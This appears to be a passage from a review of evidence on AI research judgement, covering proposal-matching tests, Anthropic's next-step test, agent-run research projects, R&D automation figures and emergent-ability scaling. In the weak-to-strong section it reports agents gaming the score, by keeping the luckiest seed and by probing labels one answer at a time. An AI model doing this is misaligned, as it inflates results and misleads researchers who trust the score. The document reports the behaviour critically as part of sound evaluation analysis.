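Low matching could mean that the agents have poor taste or just different taste. To distinguish the two, eleven reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which was which. Each document received two reviews. On scores rescaled to 0–100, the proposals rated lower than the papers overall (38.5 vs. 49.5) and on expected success (50.4 vs. 70.7). The gap was smallest for presentation.

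Half of the proposals matched a 2026 paper on at least the problem, and the rest matched none. Both halves were rated 11 points below the papers overall, but on expected success the matched half trailed by 15 points and the unmatched half by 26. Zhong and colleagues infer from this that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities, and that the low match rate reflects a lack of taste.

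The review suggests that the proposals were worse than the papers, but the comparison was biased towards the papers. Reviewers read each document's abstract, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked, whereas a proposal can only predict that it will. *ReMoE*'s abstract, for example, claims a 26% improvement in the reuse of experts. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-generated, and may have marked down work that they suspected came from an AI.

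The review also does not show that failing to match is a sign of a weak idea. Papers that no proposal matched got almost the same overall rating as matched papers (49.0 and 50.0), and slightly higher scores for expected success. The difference in the papers' expected success accounts for about a third of the widening of the gap. The rest comes from the proposals, whose expected success was 54.2 when they matched a paper and 46.6 when they did not. With 48 proposals in each half, this is modest evidence.

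Matching is unlikely to be a good sign of quality, because published papers seldom match each other. In all four fields, more than 90% of the 2026 papers had an approach that GPT-5.6 Luna could not match to any of the five most similar other papers. Many of these papers came out months after others in the reference, so the researchers who wrote them could have read new work that the agents could not. Even so, a paper picked at random would usually fail to match on approach, and that would not suggest that its researchers lacked taste.

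Comparing the models gives the strongest evidence against the inference. The matching scores below are averages over the four fields for agents that were assigned topics and had access to earlier proposals.

| Source | Idea matching | Citation matching | Overall rating by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 3.6% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 5.1% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 39.4 |
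| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 5.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 5.2% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 5.3% | 46.9 |
| Papers from 2026 | 12.3% | 18.6% | 49.5 |

Across the six models, those that matched the papers' ideas more closely tended to receive lower ratings from reviewers, with a rank correlation of −0.94. Llama 4 Scout had the closest match and the lowest rating, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the weakest match and the highest rating, almost as high as the papers'. Citation matching has a correlation of +0.89 with the rating, so models that read what researchers read may write better proposals. Six models with 16 reviewed proposals each are too few to establish either pattern, but the results don't support using idea matching to rank models by taste.

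A weak model could match researchers' choices well because its proposals are vague. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* notes that a broad forecast may resemble several later papers, so scores should be read alongside how informative the forecasts are. In that test, the older Qwen2.5 scored above GPT-4.1 and the newer Qwen3.5 scored below it. Qwen2.5's forecasts were also broader, but it is unknown how much of its lead this explains.

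Errors by the LLM judge could have a similar effect. Three people checked GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions on 40 pairs of summaries, and the majority agreed with it 87.5% of the time on problems and approaches but only 70% of the time on motivations. Zhong and colleagues chose pairs with many apparent matches, so the check doesn't measure how often the judge finds false matches in ordinary pairs. When true matches are so rare, even a low rate of false matches could account for much of a 2% score.

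The choice of models also limits the conclusion. Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are the cheaper versions in their families, and Qwen3.8-27B is small. The test includes no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. No two of the six models come from the same family, so their results cannot isolate the effect of size. *IdeaTaste* is more careful in an appendix than in its main text, and says there that low matching does not by itself imply low quality.

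### Larger models and the kinds of ideas they propose

Comparisons within model families suggest that larger models can propose kinds of ideas that are less like researchers' than those of smaller models. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each one, they gave models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier works that the paper built on, and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the papers' and models' ideas into seven categories by the gap in knowledge that motivated each idea.

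The biggest difference was in ideas that connect separate lines of work, which made up 12% of the papers' ideas and 47% to 64% of those from the nine models in the main comparison. Chen and colleagues measure the overall difference as the share of a model's ideas that would have to change category to match the papers' mix. GPT-5.4-mini also rated how generic each idea was, from 0 to 3, and the papers' ideas averaged 0.48.

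| Change | Share that would have to change category | How generic the ideas were |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 20B to 120B | 46% → 52% | 0.97 → 0.87 |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 38% → 42% | 1.25 → 1.15 |
| DeepSeek-V4, Flash to Pro | 40% → 44% | 0.92 → 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode | 38% → 59% | 1.25 → 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking mode | 40% → 47% | 0.92 → 0.89 |

In all three families, the larger model's mix of motives was further from the papers' mix. Thinking mode, which adds test-time compute, also moved the mix further away, by a large amount for Qwen3-8B. In every case, the ideas also became less generic. Strong models were not always further from the papers, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were the closest, at 35%.

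Part of the difference may come from the task. Chen and colleagues asked the models to find gaps across the given papers, which encourages ideas that connect them, and a more capable or more careful model might follow those instructions more closely. They tried other wordings and found the same preference, but the models still started from a short list of related papers, whereas researchers often start from a failed experiment or a problem they have worked on for years. If research judgement were measured by resemblance to researchers, all five changes in the table would count as declines, even though the ideas became more specific.

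## AI systems at work on real research

A test that treats researchers' choices as correct penalises a model for making a better choice. Anthropic avoided this by finding moments when its own researchers had gone off course, then asking Claude models what they would have done. Other tests give AI agents whole research projects, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published measurements of how much of their research AI now carries out, but people chose the research problem in almost all of this work.

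### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic took its cases from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. The researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model did badly on a benchmark. Anthropic picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track.

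Each model saw only the work from before the detour and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. It preferred the step from Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, 64% of the time.

A score of 50% on this test means that the judge preferred the model's step as often as one that had already turned out badly, which is not the result guessing would give. To estimate a practical ceiling, Anthropic had a model write an "ideal" next step after reading the whole session, and plotted its score on the chart. The ceiling accounts for moments when no step is clearly better, even in hindsight. But because a model also wrote the ideal steps, a judge biased towards text written by models would inflate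 the ceiling as well as the scores.

If the two models had faced separate samples of 129 moments, the standard error of the difference between them would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{129} + \frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{129}} \approx 0.061.$$

The rise of 13 percentage points is then about two standard errors, and the true rise could be from about 1 to 25 points. But the two models faced the same moments, which usually makes a comparison more precise. If the judge's verdicts on them differed at 30% of the moments, the rise would be 2.8 standard errors. Luck in the sample is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but there are other possible explanations.

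### Selection by hindsight

To check the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. In these cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two results together give a rough idea of how a model would do across a whole session. Suppose that every moment is either a detour or a strong move, that a share $d$ are detours, and that the model wins 64% of the detours and 20% of the rest. It wins more than half of all moments only if

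$$0.64d + 0.20(1 - d) > 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad d > \frac{0.30}{0.44} \approx 0.68.$$

The model's choices would be better overall only if researchers went astray at more than two-thirds of their decisions. If they went astray half the time, the model would win 42% of comparisons. Allowing for sampling error alone, the break-even point could be between about 54% and 82%. The calculation also leaves out ordinary moments that are neither detours nor strong moves. The 20% is a rounded figure for several models, so Mythos Preview may have done better or worse.

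Even a model with the same ability as the researchers would win most of the detours, because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher did badly, regardless of how the model did. For example, if the quality of every step, whether a researcher's or the model's, is an independent draw from the same distribution, a researcher's step that is better than a fraction $u$ of all steps loses to the model's with probability $1 - u$. If the detours are the worse half of the researchers' steps, $u$ averages 0.25, so the model wins 75% of them. It wins 25% of the comparisons on the better half.

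| | Detours (129) | Strong moves (127) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 51% | – |
| Mythos Preview | 64% | – |
| Several Claude models together | – | about 20% |
| Model equal to the researchers, in the simple illustration | 75% | 25% |

By this standard, the models were still behind the researchers on both kinds of moment. The standard is only approximate, because both of its figures move towards 50% if some moments are hard for everyone, and the 75% should be higher if Anthropic picked only the worst detours. Anthropic agrees that the test doesn't compare models and people on equal terms, and uses the researchers' steps as a fixed baseline for comparing models over time.

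The trend in detour scores could arise without any gain in judgement if newer Claude models suggest unusual steps more often. On a detour, the researcher's idea failed, so a tendency to suggest something unusual gives a model an advantage. The same tendency is a disadvantage when the researcher's move was strong, whereas better judgement should raise scores on both kinds of moment. Separate scores for each model on the 127 strong moves would therefore help to show whether judgement has improved.

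The choice of sessions may also favour newer models. The researchers were working with the Claude models of early 2026, probably including Opus 4.5, and some of their detours may have followed Claude's advice. If the model that gave the advice were tested on the same moment, it would tend to repeat that advice, so it could hardly beat the researcher's choice. A later model would be more likely to suggest something else.

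Hindsight also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose that a lack of memory causes seven in ten crashes of a certain kind. Checking memory first is a good decision, even though the cause will be something else three times in ten. In those cases, a judge that knows the outcome may prefer a model that happened to name the real cause. Over many moments this luck should even out between models, but it adds noise and makes the researchers look worse than they were.

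The judge preferred people on the strong moves, so it does not automatically favor Claude. A milder preference for text like its own could still decide close comparisons and inflate the trend. Better checks would be to have researchers compare the steps without knowing their source, or to use a judge from another developer.

Anthropic calls the result an early signal, and suggests that models may improve at research taste as they did at explaining jokes, which they also once failed at. It considers the test relevant because daily research is largely a chain of decisions about what to do next. Testing agents on whole projects shows whether they can combine such decisions into good research.

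### Projects with a score to improve

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of agents working on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model using only labels from a less capable one. The problem matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. On the main dataset, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The agents tried to raise the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

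$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{score of a student trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}.$$

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

Much of this difference comes from the conditions, since the people adjusted existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and have as many attempts scored as they liked. Some agents trained a model many times with different random seeds, kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. The 97% is therefore probably too high, although the best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding datasets. When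 the team tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could be noise.

The agents' results also depended on human guidance. People chose the problem and the measure of success, and in the more successful of two set-ups, each agent also started from a different broad research direction. Without these directions, the agents concentrated on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score.

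During development, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before running any experiments. Agents working from this pool did much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. The result is preliminary, but it fits Kanke's finding that agents' rankings of their own proposed experiments had no clear value. The agents did better when they could test an idea using few resources and drop it if it failed.

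The human researchers also had trouble predicting results. The agents succeeded in many directions that the team had expected to fail. Wen, Qiu and colleagues question whether such problems need taste at all, or just a wide enough variety of attempts.

Trying many varied ideas can be enough to find one that works. If each idea independently has a 2% chance of working, then 150 attempts produce at least one success with probability $1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%$. A researcher with a single attempt would need an idea with a 95% chance of working to do as well.

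A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), compared agents with a larger group of people. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained small models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared a leaderboard. Each method had about 30 minutes to train a model on one GPU.

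For comparison with the agents, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours per idea, and the team then carried out each idea and scored the result. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour, while the human ideas closed 20%.

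Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results and the researchers could not. Revision was especially valuable because a method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five benchmarks. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, but an agent could see where the method had failed and fix it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

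The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. When scores are noisy, the highest of 150 is usually partly due to luck, and choosing it afterwards takes no foresight. Before each attempt, an agent did rank a few candidate methods but ran only its first choice. Running some lower-ranked candidates too would show whether the ranking helped.

One test in the study comes closer to measuring judgement. In 30 runs the agents started from a human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. Starting from a human idea did not improve the results, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

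In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, assigned directions helped a lot. The newer agents may be better at choosing directions, but differences between the studies could also explain the results. The assigned directions in the weak-to-strong study made nine agents try different things. In the later study, a human idea gave a whole run a single starting point, which the agents could abandon after a fair try, and all the agents had read a survey of earlier research by people. The 60 runs show only that one human idea adds little when agents have a survey to read, many attempts and a score to guide them.

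Many research questions have no such score, and making 150 attempts helps only if someone can recognise the one that worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much AI safety research involves work that people find hard to check, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

### Projects without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents projects of this kind, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables was built to handle. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days,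 $3,000 of model use and separate funds for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and later reviewed the agents' work.

The two reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing computing systems and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were also good, and both reviewers noticed a resemblance to their own early ideas.

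The agents' judgement failed later, when they had to decide what a result meant and what to do about it. On the personas question, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It saw some positive results from the first, dropped the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. On the data question, the agent ruled out six approaches in 14 hours using small or artificial tests. It had 110 hours left but did not resume the search. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a conclusion that the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

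The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers and to a copy of the model acting as a referee, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. These reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made, but they listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Finding a flaw and judging how much it matters seem to be different skills, and the agents were much better at the first. It is unknown how well the AI reviewers judge papers in general, because they had no good paper to assess and may reject everything.

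These failures are a problem for the argument that research is a chain of next-step decisions. Most of the agents' individual steps were sensible, and they often reran experiments or added checks. But they never abandoned an approach and started again, even though each had used less than half of its budget for model use. A test of single steps could miss this weakness, because each extra check can look reasonable when nobody asks whether the project is worth continuing.

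More test-time compute helped with some parts of the work. In earlier trial runs, the same model without its reasoning mode skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the reviewers. With reasoning set high, the searches and writing improved, but the same basic failures remained. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software. That agent found a real dataset, which the Claude agent had used only at the end. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and still produced no new contribution.

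Two projects are very little evidence about how often agents would succeed. An agent that could complete half of all such projects would still fail both a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth reporting, which may have pushed the second agent towards its negative conclusion.

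Kirgis and colleagues state that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. They also say the team disagrees about whether the failures show poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early belief. They published the reviews so that others can examine them. Two rejections are too few to establish a success rate, but the agents left time and money unused, which is good evidence that they did not recognise how far their work was from being finished.

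### Who sets the direction at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, which rates work on a scale designed by Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at level 4 ("leads"), it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3 by August.

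A system can lead in this sense without choosing the problem. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at level 5 would identify a problem, decide what work it needs, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. Anthropic found no work at that level. If the biomedical team from earlier chose the citation tools and asked Claude to build and test them, the project could count as level 4, even though people had made the choice that tests of research judgement try to measure. The rise to 26% is evidence that people hand over larger tasks. Claude may have to make more decisions within those tasks, but the index does not measure how good they are.

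OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In this account, too, people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using categories from Epoch AI that separate deciding what to work on from designing, building, running and analysing. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text that agents produced. The amount of text is a poor measure of influence, because a one-sentence plan can commit a team to months of work and thousands of lines of code. Planning would probably be a small share of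 the text even if agents made many of the plans, so OpenAI's direct statement that people set the priorities is better evidence than the breakdown.

A more useful figure is how often people intervened. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some interventions may have corrected a poor choice of direction, while others may have only supplied a missing password or fact. Sorting them by type would show how often researchers had to replace an agent's judgement with their own.

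Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a lot even if it never acquires good taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. People could then spend most of their time setting directions, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5% and people do it no faster than before, research as a whole can speed up at most twentyfold, however fast the rest becomes. But Anthropic also says people are still better at deciding which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. The agents in the NeurIPS projects failed at these decisions, which come up throughout a project. If people have to keep making them, the human share of the work is larger and the possible speed-up is smaller.

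The companies made these measurements themselves, from internal records that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic built its index from sources such as Slack messages, and OpenAI calls its methods preliminary. The two companies also count different things, so their figures can't show which has automated more. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect automation in real use, and proposes other measures, such as the share of a company's research spending that goes on capital.

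Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several other organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could follow a sample of projects from the start and record who proposed each direction, who decided to drop it, and how it turned out.

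## Whether the improvement is smooth or abrupt

Anthropic's score for next steps rose from 51% to 64% between two Claude models, but two scores can't show whether a rise is gradual or sudden. Forecasters can extrapolate from current models if research judgement improves steadily with scale, but if it appears abruptly, a poor score today is weak evidence about models that are only slightly larger. Researchers have debated the same question for other abilities since 2022, and much of the debate is about how those abilities are scored.

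### Emergent abilities

The dispute began with BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) used it and other tests to identify dozens of emergent abilities, meaning abilities that appear only in larger models and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating smaller models' scores. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

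One of their cases shows that a model's failure at a task may not mean its design is at fault. The largest GPT-3 model could not reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the reason. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, did better than chance without the design changes they had proposed.

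Wei and colleagues already saw that scoring could partly explain the jumps. On six BIG-bench tasks, small models gave higher probabilities to the right answers as they grew, even while their test scores stayed near chance. But some of the jumps were on classification tests, which have no long answers to give partial credit for, so Wei and colleagues considered scoring an incomplete explanation at best. They also noted that better training data can lower the size at which an ability appears.

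### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the way tasks are scored explains most of these jumps. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the model's score is $p^{10}$. Raising $p$ from 80% to 95% lifts the score from 11% to 60%.

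| Accuracy on each step | Average number of wrong steps | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think the ability had appeared suddenly, although the accuracy of each step had been rising all along.

Schaeffer and colleagues link this to model size through the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. If the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, the probability of a correct token is

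$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. An answer of $L$ tokens is then entirely correct with probability of about $p(N)^L$. Both curves are smooth, but when $L$ is large, the second stays near zero for longer and then climbs steeply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether abrupt improvement depends on the scoring method, using GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Scores jumped when answers had to match exactly, but rose steadily when the same answers were scored by how many edits they needed to be correct. With more test questions, even the smallest models gave exactly correct answers more often than chance. The original tests had too few questions to detect such low accuracy.

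In published BIG-bench results, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires the exact text of the answer. The other gives full credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and nothing otherwise, so on a two-option question a model scores zero whether that probability is 40% or 49%, but gets full credit at 51%. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using the squared error of its probabilities, and the jumps in its performance disappeared.

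### Jumps that remain

Changing the metric does not remove every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks where performance remains discontinuous. The choice of metric also depends on how the answer will be used. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but someone who needs the sum of two numbers can't use an answer with one wrong digit.

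*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by their loss instead of their size. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the same mixture of text and tested repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tests, regardless of size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and mathematical word problems, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about $e^{-2.2} \approx 11\%$.

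The probability of the right exam answer, a continuous measure, also stayed flat until the same point. The squared error fell earlier, but Du and colleagues point out that it can fall without any improvement on the task. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps. Forecasting is still difficult because the flat scores before the bend give no sign of the rise that follows.

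Fine-tuning may help predict an improvement before it appears. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on a task start to improve at a smaller scale. By measuring how that scale changed with the amount of fine-tuning data, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability without fine-tuning.

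Other researchers have found that whether improvement looks smooth or abrupt depends partly on chance. Training starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on counting and addition with hundreds of seeds, then tested them on longer problems than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, even when the researchers used a continuous measure. The share of successful models generally rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trains only one model per size can see a jump if one model comes from the failing group and the next from the successful one, while different seeds can produce a smooth rise in the same experiment.

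*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen et al., 2026) found something similar in models trained on ordinary text. It studied ten training runs at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The models that gained the skill did so abruptly, when they learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the change recovered most of the skill.

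Choosing between research proposals probably uses many such skills. If a model gains them at different times, its score on a broad test could rise smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly. A test that depends on one crucial skill would be more likely to show a jump.

The dispute remains open. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance rose suddenly, declined, was noisy or showed no trend. The pattern also depended on experimental details, and one test of common sense had a clean trend in one set of experiments but not in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) concludes from later work that careful metrics reduce this irregularity but don't eliminate it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the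 suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Learning to answer the test

A model may also appear to gain an ability when it has only become better at taking the test. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the argument that larger models make better use of examples in a prompt, and that extra training helps them follow instructions.

In the Qwen2.5 family, Zhao and colleagues found a clear case where a difference in answer format could easily be mistaken for a difference in knowledge by someone who looked only at the scores. They reset part of the 0.5-billion-parameter model using 80 different seeds, then trained each version on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions scored near 0% on MMLU because they had not learned to give a valid answer, while others scored 25%, the level expected from guessing, or higher.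 With the same mixture, all versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher.

### Scores by model size on SciJudgeBench

The most detailed comparison of model sizes in research judgement uses the same Qwen2.5 family. Tong and colleagues tested five sizes before and after training them on citations. The table gives their both-orders scores, where guessing gives 25%.

| Test | Version | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
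|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Untrained | 5.3% | 28.0% | 50.2% | 58.2% | 63.5% |
| Main test | Trained | 61.9% | 72.8% | 76.6% | 79.9% | 81.5% |
| Papers from 2025 | Untrained | 23.3% | 25.1% | 47.1% | 56.1% | 59.3% |
| Papers from 2025 | Trained | 66.3% | 65.9% | 68.8% | 72.5% | 73.9% |
| Peer reviewers' scores | Untrained | 1.6% | 15.2% | 46.6% | 42.6% | 58.4% |
| Peer reviewers' scores | Trained | 73.7% | 78.4% | 78.2% | 85.4% | 84.8% |

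On the main test, the untrained models show the usual pattern of an emergent ability. The two smallest score below or close to chance, and the next largest scores twice chance. The trained models improve much more gradually with size. Tong and colleagues also report that their Qwen3 models' scores rose steadily during training, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

Other scores support the earlier suspicion that the smallest untrained model did so badly because of how it answered. It scored 5.3% on the main test but 23.3% on papers from 2025, while the four larger models' scores differed by at most about four points between these tests. Better judgement about newer papers seems an unlikely reason for one model to improve so much. It also scored below chance on MMLU-Pro (6.4%), which usually offers ten options, and on GPQA (10.1%), a set of science questions with four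 options. Yet it solved 69.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, which ask for a number instead of a letter. It seems to have had particular trouble with multiple-choice questions, perhaps because it often gave no valid answer.

### The effect of position bias

Position bias could produce a similar jump even if every answer were valid. Suppose that a model has a fixed judgement of 70%, meaning that whenever it decides by content, it picks the more cited paper 70% of the time and makes the same choice in both orders. On a share $s$ of pairs, it instead picks the same position both times and is right once, so

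$$\text{both-orders score} = 0.7(1-s), \qquad \text{single-order accuracy} = 0.7(1-s) + 0.5s.$$

If $s$ falls from 90% to 10% and the model's judgement stays the same, the both-orders score rises from 7% to 63%, while single-order accuracy rises only from 52% to 68%.

The next table shows what $s$ would have to be for a fixed judgement of 70% to produce the untrained models' scores on the main test.

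| Parameters | Both-orders score | Share of pairs that position decides | Single-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 5.3% | 92% | 52% |
| 3B | 28.0% | 60% | 58% |
| 7B | 50.2% | 28% | 64% |
| 14B | 58.2% | 17% | 67% |
| 32B | 63.5% | 9% | 68% |

Under this explanation, weaker position bias alone raises the both-orders score by 58 points and single-order accuracy by 17 points. The explanation is possible, but the close fit is not evidence for it, because adjusting $s$ can match any score below 70%.

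The reported scores limit what each model's single-order accuracy could have been. The smallest model's was at most 52.7%, which it would reach if its choice changed with the order on every pair it failed. The largest model's was at least 63.5%, so single-order accuracy rose by at least 11 points across the family. However, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy could have been as high as 64%, so there may have been no rise beyond that size.

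Even the trained models' scores don't prove that judgement improves with size. All five scores could arise if every model were 81.5% accurate when position didn't decide its choice, and position decided the choice in 24% of pairs for the smallest model, 11% for the next and none for the largest. It seems more likely that judgement also improved, since the models that Mule and colleagues trained on experimental results usually kept their choice when the order changed. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters also did worse on BrainBench, which position bias did not affect.

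To test this explanation, researchers would need three more figures for each model size: its accuracy in each order, the share of pairs on which it picked the same position twice, and the share of unusable answers. If position bias explains the jump, the share of repeated positions should fall steeply as models get larger, while accuracy on the remaining pairs should stay about the same. But the remaining pairs may be easier than the rest, and which pairs remain may change as a model becomes more consistent.

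Probabilities would give a cleaner measure. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering "A" are $b + d$ when the more cited paper is in position A and $b - d$ when it is in position B, where $b$ is the model's bias toward position A and $d$ is its preference for the more cited paper. The model is right in both orders only if $d > |b|$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such scores generally as the probability that a hidden quantity exceeds a threshold, $\mathbb{P}\{Z > \tau\}$. Such a score can change sharply even if $Z$ changes smoothly, and here the threshold, $|b|$, changes too.

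For example, if $d$ follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the model prefers the more cited paper on 69% of pairs. Lowering $b$ from 2 to 0.2 raises the both-orders score from 7% to 62% without changing those preferences. Half the difference between the two log-odds equals $d$, so a tester can measure the preference without the effect of position. Because the models in this test reason in writing before they answer, the tester would have to give them each pair many times in each order and count how often they answer "A". The Qwen2.5 models are free to download, so outside researchers could do this.

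### Noise, gaps and the human level

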